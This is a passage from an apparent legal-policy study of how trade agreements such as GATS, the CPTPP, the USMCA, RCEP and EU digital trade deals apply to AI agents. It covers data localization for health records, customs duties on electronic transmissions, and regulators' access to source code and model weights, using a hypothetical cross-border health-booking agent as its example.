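The June order named only one American company, so the issue did not arise. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), records the order as specific to that firm. If the Commerce Department gave the same order to the American subsidiary of a European developer, the EU might have a claim, and the United States would invoke Article XIV bis. On the Russian panel's approach, the United States would have to state its security interest clearly enough to show that it was invoking the exception sincerely. A letter without details would be weak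 support, although the United States could withhold secret information. The choice of target could also cause difficulty. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation about a link with the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply chain risk.

The order raised a different safety problem for Country B. If the company in Country A had built its health agent on Mythos 5, the agent would have stopped working on 12 June, and patients in Country B could have been without it for more than two weeks. Country B would have had no claim against the United States under GATS. It could protect its patients by requiring every health agent to have a backup model from a second supplier in another country. That rule would apply equally to local and foreign companies, and Country B could cite the June shutdown as evidence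 that it was necessary. Requiring the backup model to come from Country B would be much harder to justify, because a Canadian or French model would also have kept the agent running.

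## Data flows and rules that keep data in the country

Country B's fourth rule requires health records to stay in the country, a requirement trade lawyers call data localization. It is probably the hardest of the five rules for a company that runs its agent from abroad to comply with, because the agent has to receive the user's data before it can do anything for her. GATS has no article devoted to data flows, so many governments have negotiated rules on them in digital trade agreements.

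### What one booking sends abroad

Suppose again that the company in Country A uses a model from a developer in Country D and rents computing from a cloud provider in Country E. One booking then produces these transfers:

| Step | Data | Where it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reads the photo | The image, often with the time and place that the phone recorded | The company in Country A and the model developer in Country D |
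| It looks for a clinic | The user's address, her free days and the urgency of the case | Country A and D, then several booking systems in Country B |
| It books a slot | Her name, date of birth and reason for the visit | Country A and D, then one clinic in Country B |
| It pays the deposit | Her card details | Country A, then a payment company |
| It keeps a log | Most of the above | The data centre in Country E |

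A website that sells train tickets asks for the same few personal details each time, but the data an agent needs depends on the task. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the software around it usually sends the conversation so far with every request. If the booking takes 20 steps, the photo may go to Country D 20 times. An agent with access to the user's inbox and calendar will also send data about her friends and colleagues, who never agreed to it.

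Country B could mean at least three things by "stay":

- **A copy duty.** The company must keep a copy of each record in Country B but may use another copy abroad.
- **A storage duty.** The company may store records only in Country B, but its systems and staff in Country A may read them there.
- **A transfer ban.** No health record may leave Country B at all.

A rule that only requires a company to keep a copy of its data in the country costs little to follow. A million photos of 3 megabytes each take up 3 terabytes, which can be stored in a data centre for less than US$200 a month, although rebuilding the company's database to separate one country's users costs more. Under a transfer ban, the company has to run the whole model on machines in Country B, and an engineer in Country A is not allowed to open a user's file when the user complains about bad advice.

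### When localization works as a ban under GATS

Chu, Du and Pham write in *Personal Data Transfer* that localization can interfere with mode 1 commitments, either by closing off remote supply or by forcing the supplier to set up locally. The effect depends on the version of the rule. Under a copy duty or a storage duty, the company can still serve users remotely from Country A, so the rule looks more like a condition on supply, such as a driving test, than a ban like the American one on remote betting. Country A's better claim would be national treatment, since the cost falls mainly on foreign companies.

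A transfer ban is more serious. If the company could comply by renting processors in Country B, it would arguably still supply the service in mode 1. But somebody has to monitor the agent and investigate and correct its errors, and the ban stops anyone in Country A from seeing the records needed for that. The company would have to employ people in Country B, so Country A could argue that the ban is a zero quota, like a rule that the approving nurse must live in Country B.

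Country A could make that claim only about bookings, because Country B has promised nothing on medical advice in mode 1. If Country B answered that a booking isn't a health record, it would be conceding that its health-record rule doesn't cover bookings. In practice, bookings and health records are hard to separate, since an urgent appointment with a dermatologist reveals something about the patient's health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that even a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines contains health data.

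The GATS Annex on Telecommunications comes closest to a data-flow rule. It requires members to let foreign suppliers use public networks to move information across borders, but only for services in the member's schedule. Members may take measures necessary to protect the security and confidentiality of messages. A member that breaches the rule could also invoke privacy as a defense under Article XIV(c), but its measure would have to satisfy the necessity test and the chapeau.

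### How newer agreements protect data flows

The CPTPP has two separate duties, set out in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*. Members must allow a company to transfer information across borders for its business, including personal information, and they may not make it use or place servers in their territory as a condition for doing business there. The USMCA and RCEP have similar pairs of duties. RCEP, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, links China, Japan, Korea, Australia and New Zealand with the countries of Southeast Asia. The agreements differ mainly in their exceptions:

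| Agreement | When a country may restrict data flows | When it may require local servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPTPP | For a legitimate public policy objective, without arbitrary discrimination and no more than the objective requires | On the same conditions |
| USMCA | Similar, but the measure must be necessary, and a footnote limits rules that single out cross-border transfers | The article has no exception of its own |
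| RCEP | When the country itself considers it necessary | When the country itself considers it necessary |
| EU–UK agreement | For privacy, if the law offers general ways to transfer data | On the same condition |

The CPTPP does not list the objectives that count as legitimate. Country B could therefore rely on aims that GATS Article XIV does not mention, such as keeping records available for medical research.

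The USMCA is stricter. Under its footnote, printed in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), a restriction loses the exception if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, in a way that harms the competitive position of another member's suppliers. The Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) shows that the United States and Japan put almost the same footnote in their digital trade agreement. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation* also prefers the USMCA's main clause, which forbids members to prohibit transfers, to the CPTPP's, which requires them to allow transfers. On this view, the CPTPP wording treats restrictions as normal and free flow as a concession. A tribunal seems unlikely to decide a case on that difference, so the footnote matters far more.

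A government that does not want to localize data can easily accept either text. China would have had more trouble doing so, and RCEP accordingly gives its members more discretion. A member may restrict transfers or require local servers for a legitimate objective, and footnotes let the member itself decide whether the measure is necessary. The measure must not amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Other members cannot dispute a measure that a country considers necessary for its essential security.

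In *The Digital Decide*, James Bacchus, a former chairman of the Appellate Body, calls RCEP's exceptions self-judging and wants to keep them out of any WTO agreement. The criticism is fair, and RCEP is even weaker than its exceptions suggest, because the whole chapter, published by Australia's foreign and trade ministry as *Electronic Commerce*, is excluded from the agreement's dispute settlement. A member that objects can ask for consultations and then refer the matter to a joint committee. Vietnam does not have to follow the two data rules until January 2027, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar can ask for three more years.

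The EU was slow to accept data-flow clauses because it feared that a trade tribunal might overrule its privacy law. Its trade agreement with the UK prohibits a list of restrictions, such as requiring companies to store data locally. A separate clause lets each side protect personal data as it chooses, including by limiting transfers, provided that its law allows transfers under generally applicable conditions, for example through standard contracts between sender and recipient. The EU can therefore keep the GDPR, but neither side could use this clause to defend a complete ban on sending personal data abroad.

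The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 February 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*). It bars data localization but allows non-discriminatory measures for legitimate public policy objectives (Digital Policy Alert, *European Union and Singapore published Digital Trade Agreement*, 2025). EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, finds the privacy safeguards insufficient and ambiguous, and objects that the EU has never formally found Singapore's privacy law adequate. The second objection matters less than it seems, because a trade agreement does not replace such a finding and European companies still have to meet the GDPR's conditions when they send personal data to Singapore.

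The agreement with Singapore also reaffirms each side's right to regulate for aims such as public health and privacy. According to *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024), a commentary on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, such provisions probably have little impact. They might help a tribunal interpret an unclear exception, but they don't create a new one.

### The health-record rule under two treaties

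If Countries A and B both belong to the CPTPP and Country B adopts the transfer ban, Country A no longer has to find a relevant entry in Country B's GATS schedule. It has to show that the company is a service supplier of Country A and that the ban restricts transfers for the company's business, which is easy. The ban also effectively requires local servers, because the company cannot process the photos outside Country B.

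Country B might avoid the data rules in two ways without relying on the public policy exception. First, the chapter does not cover information held or processed by or on behalf of a government. Public hospital records would probably fall outside it, but a photo that a patient sends directly to a private company would not. Second, Country B may have reserved health care when it joined. The CPTPP's data duties do not apply to the parts of a measure that such a reservation protects, so a broad reservation could exempt the entire ban on medical photos.

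Without a reservation, Country B would have to defend the ban as a privacy measure. Its strongest argument is that Country A's police or courts could demand the photos. Encryption doesn't fully prevent this, because the model normally has to process the photo unencrypted. Country A could propose that the company read the photo, send the advice, delete its own copy within an hour and store the permanent record in Country B. Country A's courts could not obtain the company's copy once it was deleted. This would achieve most of what Country B wants while letting the agent work from abroad, so the ban probably restricts transfers more than privacy requires.

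Country A would also look at how local clinics handle patient data. If they send skin samples and patient details to a foreign laboratory, or keep backups with a foreign cloud company, the ban would look like arbitrary discrimination against the agent.

A duty to keep a local copy of data is easier to defend under the CPTPP. It breaches only the rule on servers, because data can still leave the country. A local copy helps if Country B's regulator needs records quickly after an accident. Country A would suggest that the company instead promise to produce records within a day, and Country B would have to show that foreign companies had missed such deadlines.

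Under the USMCA, the transfer ban would almost certainly not qualify for the data-flow exception. The ban lets a clinic send records to a local company but not to one in Country A, and the footnote rules out treating transfers differently only because they cross a border. Country B would do better to allow transfers to any recipient that meets stated security standards. It could then refuse a company in Country A for failing those standards, as it would a local company.

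A health care reservation might not help Country B either. The USMCA preserves reservations against its services and investment chapters, but it has no equivalent of the CPTPP clause that extends those reservations to the data duties. This could be the most important difference between the two agreements for a government that has always kept health care out of its trade commitments.

The USMCA's ban on local server requirements has no exception of its own, but this matters less for Country B because the general exceptions chapter applies paragraphs (a) to (c) of GATS Article XIV to digital trade (International Trade Administration, 2023). Country B could defend even a duty to keep a local copy of data on health or privacy grounds, but the duty would have to serve one of the aims in those paragraphs and pass the necessity test from the *Gambling* case. The USMCA takes a more practical approach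 to banking, where it bars local server requirements as long as the financial regulator has immediate, continuing access to data stored abroad. A similar rule would suit health records.

Patrick Leblond argues in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* that Canada's commitments under both agreements could undo the effect of future data protection laws. The health case supports this for absolute bans, mainly under the USMCA, but less so for laws that set conditions on transfers, as most privacy laws do.

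### Complaints about data rules and how they ended

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China. Draft rules at the time would have extended similar duties to many other companies. In September 2017 the United States asked China, in a paper for the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, not to put the final measures into force until it had dealt with foreign concerns. Japan also raised the subject in the Council. No government asked for a WTO dispute panel, and China passed a data security law and a personal information law in 2021.

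China relaxed some of these rules in March 2024. It exempted transfers necessary for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking or a cross-border payment, from its security assessment and related procedures. The exemption covers much of what an AI travel agent would do. Chinese officials wanted to attract foreign investment at the time, so it is difficult to say how much the complaints in Geneva contributed.

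Under the GDPR, the European Commission can find that a country protects personal data adequately, and data may then flow there freely. Transfers to other countries need safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or must rely on narrow exceptions. Chu and colleagues consider whether this breaks the MFN rule. They point out that the EU distinguishes between countries by the quality of their privacy law, not by origin, so a complaining government could not rely on the presumption of likeness under *Argentina–Financial Services*. If it did prove likeness, it could argue that contract clauses burden its companies more than an adequacy finding would. They conclude that the privacy exception could justify any breach.

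The conclusion is probably right about the GDPR's basic design, but the EU would have more trouble satisfying the chapeau. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have an adequacy finding. A government that had applied and failed could compare its law with the laws of countries that succeeded, and the EU would have to explain each difference.

No government has challenged the GDPR before a WTO panel, and EU court rulings on data transfers have mattered more to American AI companies than anything in GATS. The successful challenges came from Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who thought the EU allowed transfers to the United States too freely. The Court of Justice struck down the EU's arrangements for these transfers in 2015 and again in 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The EU adopted a third arrangement in 2023, and its General Court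 rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

According to the European Data Protection Board, a person who gives her own data directly to a company abroad does not make a "transfer" under the GDPR. A patient in Lyon could therefore send her photo to the health agent in Country A without contract clauses, though the company would have to follow the rest of the GDPR. If her clinic sent the photo for her, the transfer rules would apply.

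India's central bank shows how a regulator can enforce data localization without any trade ruling. In 2018, the bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. In 2021, it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers because they had not complied. The companies moved the data, and the bank lifted the last of the three bans in 2022.

The current dispute is in North America. Wilson Center's *Digital Trade under the USMCA* reports that experts worry about Mexico's compliance with the data-flow and server-location rules, partly because the Mexican government emphasizes sovereignty so strongly. Some of what they fear may be lawful, because the digital chapter does not cover government purchasing. Mexico can therefore require a contractor that runs a public health database to keep it in the country, but it could not easily require the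 same of a private AI health agent. The three governments are reviewing the whole agreement. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) found no legally effective change to the digital rules by 18 October, and the US government is taking comments until 12 January 2027.

### The E-Commerce Agreement

A WTO agreement on data flows would have prevented much of this patchwork. In December 2017 a group of members, including the United States, announced talks on electronic commerce, and about 90 eventually took part. The United States at first wanted rules close to the USMCA's, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, localization and source code, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, said later that year that some digital trade provisions, including those on source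 code, amounted to "policy suicide", according to *Digital Economy Agreements* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer, 2025).

The negotiators dropped the three subjects and finished a text in July 2024. *MC14* (Kanth 2026) lists its 38 articles from a draft, and they cover matters such as electronic signatures, invoices, spam and cybersecurity. The United States did not join. Kanth's sources say it objected to the exceptions for security and personal data protection, among other points.

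The participants wanted to add the text to the WTO's rules as a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that accept it. That needs the consent of the entire membership, and some members have blocked it since the first request in February 2025. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 members decided to go ahead among themselves. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), their joint statement, puts their share of world trade at about 70%. Once 45 members have accepted the agreement, it will enter into force for them. By June the group had grown to 67, and its Singaporean coordinator called mid-2027 an ambitious but feasible target, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Ratification takes time even in willing countries such as Switzerland,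 which opened a public consultation in October that runs until 28 January 2027.

Other members object to the arrangement itself. India has asked on what institutional basis it operates without consensus. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate on this in the WTO's General Council in July. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance, but objected that the participants planned, without consulting everyone else, to use WTO staff to support the agreement and the WTO's director-general as its depositary, the official who receives the ratifications. The United States said that the agreement is "not a WTO agreement". The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed her to certify the text and that WTO rules did not prevent it. The participants answered India's questions in writing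 on 24 September.

India's objection is more about the WTO than about digital trade. Nothing prevents 45 countries from making a treaty with each other, as the CPTPP's members did, and Jane Kelsey, a law professor who criticises the agreement, accepts that this would have been relatively uncontroversial. She objects that the participants present the result as a WTO instrument and have created their own arbitration procedure alongside the WTO's. The dispute could matter to a government that later wants to enforce the agreement, but it does not affect the duties the participants accept towards each other.

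Those duties would change little for the health agent. A contract would not be invalid merely because the parties made it electronically, which helps with the clinic booking, but national law would still decide whether an agent can commit its user to pay. Members must also have laws that protect consumers and personal data. But the text has no rule that lets the photo leave Country B, no rule against requiring local servers, and no rule on source code, and AI does not appear in any of the 38 article headings. If Countries A and B had no other digital agreement, Country A would still have to rely on GATS to challenge the health-record rule. The agreement provides for later talks on the subjects it omits.

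### The end of the ban on customs duties

At the same conference, WTO members failed to renew an older promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they had made at intervals since 1998. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that this moratorium was politically important but not enforceable through WTO disputes, because members had never made it part of a binding agreement. Members had revived it after two earlier lapses, which followed failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. This time members disagreed about the moratorium itself. Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years, while the United States wanted almost five.

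Members had also never agreed on what the moratorium covered. Some read it as protecting only the transmission of bits, and others as also protecting the value of the content. The difference is large for an agent that charges US$20 a month, because the bits themselves are worth almost nothing. Indonesia, the only member to have created a tariff category for some digital goods, relies on the narrow reading.

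Two smaller groups have kept the promise among themselves. The E-Commerce Agreement will ban customs duties on both electronic transmissions and their content, and 23 members announced in May that they would not charge each other such duties. Most digital trade agreements have a similar clause. All of these commitments allow ordinary internal taxes such as VAT.

A government outside these groups could now, in theory, charge a customs duty on foreign agents. Services don't pass through customs, so it would probably need payment companies to collect the duty. GATS would also limit the duty. If Country B charged 10% on foreign booking agents and nothing on local ones, it would break its national treatment promise on data processing. It made no such promise on medical advice from abroad, so it could charge the duty there as long as it treated all foreign countries alike.

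Mexico may be the first test. The Wilson Center reported that Mexico has a law that would tax digital products if the moratorium ended, and that experts thought this would violate the USMCA. They would be right if the charge applied to imports as such, because the USMCA forbids customs duties and other import charges on digital products but does not prohibit internal taxes.

### AI clauses and the ASEAN agreement

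Burri and colleagues counted ten digital economy agreements (treaties that deal only with digital trade) by November 2025. All ten restrict localization and include rules on data flows, with exceptions. Singapore leads this trend and the EU has joined it, while the United States has preferred to include a few digital commitments in wider trade deals, such as those with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025.

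The ten Southeast Asian countries substantially concluded talks on the region's own version in October 2025. Euronews' *Southeast Asian nations sign digital trade deal to ease payments* (2026) reported the signing on 15 November 2026. The agreement is supposed to make it easier to sell, receive payments and share data across the region. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam already follow the CPTPP's data rules. Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have only RCEP's, so a data clause with a real necessity test would change most for them. For example, if an Indonesian rule on records restricted a health agent run from Singapore, Singapore could challenge the rule, which RCEP leaves to Indonesia's own judgement.

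How far trade agreements regulate AI depends on what counts as an AI clause. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 study by Sisto and van der Marel, found 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements and classified 60% of them as binding. Its definition includes customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection and intellectual property, so an agreement can be counted as having many AI-related provisions without mentioning AI. The provisions closest to AI policy, on standards and data innovation, are more often non-binding.

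The study also estimates that, in sectors that use a lot of AI, deeper binding provisions are associated with about 13% more trade and deeper non-binding ones with about 12%. The study treats this as evidence that soft cooperation works. Governments may instead be signing cooperative clauses with partners whose trade is already growing, though the model controls for trends in each pair of countries. The data on agreements end in 2022, so the estimates provide little evidence about trade in AI agents.

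In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) scored 16 agreements among 50 countries on five subjects, including privacy, data flows and the location of servers. The average score was 30 out of 75. Clauses on data flows and localization were often binding, while those on open government data and digital infrastructure were weak and scattered.

The scores need some care because they measure a clause's wording and position more than its legal effect. Khorana and Mahate treat the data-flow clause in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, between Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and Korea, as merely recognizing that data flows are useful. Burri and colleagues report that a protocol in force since March 2024 made the agreement's data-flow and localization rules subject to dispute settlement. A government planning a rule on health records would need to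 know about the protocol.

Most clauses that name AI are promises to cooperate. Under the same partnership agreement, members agree to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. Singapore has signed separate memoranda on AI with Australia and Korea, and Burri and colleagues note that such memoranda create no legal obligations. The company in Country A could not use any of these texts against Country B's approval rule or its pre-release test. The CPTPP's data clauses, whose drafters were thinking mainly of cloud storage and online shops, would help it more with the health records.

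## Access to source code, algorithms and model weights

Country B's fifth rule lets its regulator inspect a health agent's model weights and source code, the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Companies usually keep both secret, since a rival with a copy could sell much the same product without paying to develop it. Neither GATS nor the E-Commerce Agreement has a rule on source code, so Country A could challenge the inspection rule directly only under a digital trade agreement that does.

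The CPTPP's source code clause probably came from Japan. *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015), by the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects, traces it to a leaked Japanese proposal for a separate services treaty. The Center thought the clause addressed a problem that did not exist, because no country was likely to demand source code from the whole software trade. Earlier that year, however, China had suspended rules that would have made companies selling technology to its banks hand over their source code.

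### What the clauses forbid

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars a member from requiring access to source code, or its transfer, as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software in its territory. The clause protects only mass-market software owned by a person or company from another member, and it excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement doesn't define "mass-market", but the term probably covers an agent on sale to the public and not a version built for one hospital.

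A CPTPP government may order a company to modify its code so that it complies with the law. This power covers only modification, although the Software Freedom Law Center reads it as an exemption for disclosure that regulations require. Country B could therefore order the company to fix a fault, but it has no express right to see the code that causes it.

The USMCA clause, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, has no mass-market limit and also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code". But it has an exception, absent from the CPTPP, that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available to the regulator "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The power to order preservation is useful for AI because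 a company may replace the version that gave bad advice before anybody complains.

The EU–UK agreement has a broader ban. Neither side may require access to source code that belongs to the other side's companies, whether or not the demand is a condition of sale. Courts and competition authorities may still require access, as may regulators acting under laws on "public safety with regard to users online". For certification procedures, a government can also rely on the general exceptions, which resemble GATS Article XIV.

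The EU's agreement with Singapore, published as the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), gives regulators the most freedom to require source code. They may do so before or after a product goes on sale, to check that it complies with laws pursuing legitimate public policy objectives. Bodies that assess conformity under government powers may do the same. The footnotes include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the possible objectives.

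These clauses are hard to apply to an agent that runs abroad. The CPTPP and USMCA refer to the import, sale or use of software in the regulating country's territory, and Country B could argue that they do not cover the health agent because its software never leaves Country A. Country A has the better argument, because a patient who opens the agent on her phone in Country B is using the software there.

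Ownership may be a bigger problem for Country A. If the company built its agent on a model from Country D, the model's code and weights belong to the developer there, so an agreement between Countries A and B would not protect them. The company probably couldn't hand them over, so Country B's rule would in effect ban agents whose model developers refuse to cooperate. Country A might therefore do better with a market access claim under GATS.

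### Before release, in routine checks and after an accident

Country B's regulator might want the agent's source code at three different times:

| Agreement | Before release | Routine checks after release | After a missed melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPTPP | Only under a general exception | Only under a general exception, if refusal would cost the company its market | Probably, if refusal leads only to a fine |
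| USMCA | Arguably, for an examination of one agent | Yes, for an inspection of one agent | Yes |
| EU–UK | Only under a general exception, unless online safety law covers it | Probably, under online safety law | Probably, and a court may order it |
| EU–Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the CPTPP, Country B would have to defend a pre-release code inspection as necessary to protect health. Country A would propose instead that the regulator test the agent on photographs with known diagnoses. Such a test finds missed melanomas more reliably than reading code does, so Country B would probably lose. After an accident, a demand for code is a condition of sale if the regulator suspends the agent until the company complies, but not obviously so if the company risks only a fine.

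A health care reservation might not protect the rule either. The CPTPP paragraph that exempts reserved measures from the data duties does not mention the source code article. Country B could argue that the reservation still applies, because another paragraph makes the source code article "subject to" the reservations in the services chapter, but the omission from the first paragraph looks deliberate.

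The USMCA exception depends heavily on the word "specific", but the wording is less restrictive than Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025). The group says the limit allows redress only after documented harm, and that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. But the exception covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and inspections, such as those of restaurant kitchens, can take place before anyone is harmed. Country B could therefore examine one agent's code before deciding on its licence.

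A law that made every company deposit its code with the regulator would be much harder to fit under the exception. A law that required a separate examination of every agent would fall between these two cases. Each examination would be specific, but together they would make disclosure a condition of sale, which the clause is supposed to prevent. Country B would be less likely to breach the clause if its regulator asked for code only when other tests were inconclusive.

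The online safety exception in the EU–UK agreement fits an agent that might tell a patient to ignore a melanoma, but not a hiring agent that rejects older applicants, because hiring decisions don't put anyone's safety at risk. Unless a court ordered access, the regulator in the hiring case would have to argue that access was necessary to enforce discrimination law.

### Are weights source code?

None of the four agreements defines source code. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A regulator investigating the health agent would want several things besides the program itself:

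| Item | Source code? | Algorithm under the USMCA? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program that connects the model to clinics and payments | Yes | Yes |
| The system prompt, the company's standing written instructions to the model | Arguable | Arguable, if it sets out steps |
| The weights | Probably not | Probably not |
| The training data | No | No |
| The logs of what the agent did | No | No |

In ordinary usage, source code is instructions that a programmer can read and edit. Nobody writes a model's weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model classified one mole as a melanoma and another as a freckle. The EU–UK agreement's article on computer services supports reading the term this way, because it describes computer programs as sets of instructions.

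The USMCA's reference to algorithms makes the question harder. To assess a photo, the computer multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, which is a defined sequence of steps. A developer could argue that the sequence is incomplete without the weights. But the clause protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are normally stored in a separate file.

Javier Ruiz Diaz takes the opposite view in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement*, a critical 2025 study that a Left member of the European Parliament commissioned. He argues that source code in AI systems now includes training data and model parameters (weights), based on frameworks for open-source AI. Those frameworks set out what a developer must share so that others can rebuild or change a model, not what "source code" means in a treaty. The best-known one, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024,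 also lists code and parameters separately.

The purpose of the clauses provides a better argument for including weights. If governments wanted to protect software companies' secrets, it would be odd to cover a few thousand lines of ordinary code and leave out the file that cost millions of dollars to train. Irion and Williams (2020), in *Prospective Policy Study on Artificial Intelligence and EU Trade Policy*, observe that leading companies give away many of their machine-learning tools because training data matters more than code. The Appellate Body's ruling on Chinese music also allows generic words to cover new technology, but "source code" is a technical term, and a tribunal would probably hesitate to stretch it that far.

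If the clauses do not cover model weights, Country B may demand them without using any of the exceptions, and part of the critics' case fails. Companies would also have no protection under the clauses for what may be their most valuable secret. ICPA lists a side letter or interpretation on source code and model weights among the possible changes in the USMCA review, and neither would be needed if the present text were clear.

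System prompts are closer to source code, because an employee writes them and they shape what the agent does. The prompt might tell the health agent never to call a mole harmless and to offer an appointment within two weeks if it has any doubt. Many companies store prompts in their program files, so the source code would contain them. The case for treating a prompt as source code is weaker if an employee types it into a settings page. Under the CPTPP and the two EU agreements, Country B could avoid most of the dispute by asking for a description of the company's instructions.

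Training data and logs are the easiest materials for regulators to demand, because the source code clauses don't limit access to them. A photograph of a mole in a training set isn't an instruction, and neither is a log entry showing that the agent booked a clinic at 10:42. Privacy and trade secret law may still limit access to both.

### What the EU AI Act lets authorities request

The EU AI Act also treats these items separately. Authorities that supervise high-risk systems can see the documentation and the data used for training and testing, remotely where appropriate, and can ask for logs. They may see source code only after a reasoned request, if it is necessary to check compliance and tests and documents have not been enough. An outside certifier may also access the trained model only as a last resort. For general-purpose models, the Commission may request access through an application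 programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or by other technical means, including source code.

The Act's sequence would fit the trade agreements well. If a French authority requested the code of a hiring agent that a British company sold in France, the request would probably fall outside the EU–UK agreement's online safety exception. But the authority could point out that the Act had already required it to try all less intrusive means, which is close to what the necessity test requires.

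The fit may be deliberate. A press report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, describes internal Commission documents that the law professor Kristina Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the report, the Commission restricted access to source code for authorities and outside auditors in the draft Act because of a digital trade agreement. If so, a source code clause affected AI regulation without any government starting a dispute. It is unclear how much access the clause removed, because EU trade secrets law might have led to a similar result.

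The agreement with Singapore came later and allows more. Ruiz Diaz still complains that the Commission has not explained in detail its claim that the exceptions leave room for its digital laws. That is a fair complaint, but a certifier's request for a health agent's code fits the agreement's text well. On 13 November 2025 the European Parliament approved the agreement and rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with EU law, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*.

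### The dispute over audits

Critics worry most about scrutiny by people outside government. Irion (2021), in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the German federation of consumer organisations, concluded that the EU's proposed source code clause restricted the EU's own right to regulate AI in several important ways. EDRi says that such clauses could severely limit audits even though the agreements let public authorities see code.

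The treaty texts support part of this criticism. The bans apply regardless of who receives the code, but the USMCA's exception allows disclosure only to a regulatory body. If Country B required health agents to open their code to university researchers or a patients' association before going on sale, it would breach the USMCA clause and need a general exception to justify the requirement. The regulator could probably hire the same researchers and bind them to secrecy. The Singapore agreement has a similar gap, since its exception covers authorities, courts and conformity assessment bodies but not unions or consumer groups.

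Outside groups can often learn a lot about software without seeing its code. Ruiz Diaz describes an Italian case about an app that assigned work to couriers and measured their performance. Investigators examined the app on phones, without its source code, and found signs of privacy violations. The data protection authority issued an order against the employer. This undermines the claim that regulators need the code to find grounds for an investigation. But the work was slow, and Ruiz Diaz doubts that investigators could repeat it for many companies.

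A duty to explain a system may be more useful to workers than a duty to publish code. Spain requires delivery platforms to give workers' representatives technical details of how their algorithms work. The EU's source code clauses largely don't restrict such a duty because they don't mention algorithms. Under the USMCA, a company might argue that a detailed explanation discloses the algorithm. Requiring a list of the main factors, such as a courier's speed and ratings, should be allowed, but requiring a step-by-step account of how the app ranks couriers might not be.

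Industry groups see the clauses as protection against governments that require companies to disclose secrets in exchange for market access. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, counts the source code rule among the chapter's most important commitments. Australia's government told its software companies that the clause would protect them from having to hand over valuable source code when they sold abroad. The fear of forced disclosure is reasonable, because a leaked file can't be made secret again and a foreign company may have little recourse against the regulator that leaked it.

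The clauses are less effective against pressure to transfer technology, the practice that caused most of the concern. Ruiz Diaz quotes a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, which found that 20% of European firms there had felt such pressure, typically through joint ventures. A source code clause doesn't stop a government from requiring a local partner. China also belongs to none of the four agreements, and RCEP, which it did join, only lists source code as a subject for discussion. Ruiz Diaz therefore argues that a clause with Singapore solves a problem that hardly exists. Defenders of the clause could reply that rules agreed with reliable partners set a standard for later negotiations with less reliable ones.

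The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, makes a related argument in its *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025): the USMCA's rules have proved durable and flexible, and other countries have copied its limits on source code demands in agreements among themselves. Other countries have copied the limits, but not always with the same exceptions. The EU's agreement with Singapore expressly allows access before sale, which suggests that the EU did not think its clause with the UK gave regulators enough latitude.

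The clauses in the Singapore agreement don't restrict real investigations, and those in the USMCA mostly don't. The CPTPP has no sentence that protects investigations, so a regulator investigating a death would have to argue either that its demand for access isn't a condition of sale or that a general exception applies.

### Testing the agent without its code

Country B can learn a lot by using the agent as a patient would. Its regulator could run the photograph test through an API and ask the agent to book appointments at test clinics. The regulator would not see the code, so none of the clauses should apply.

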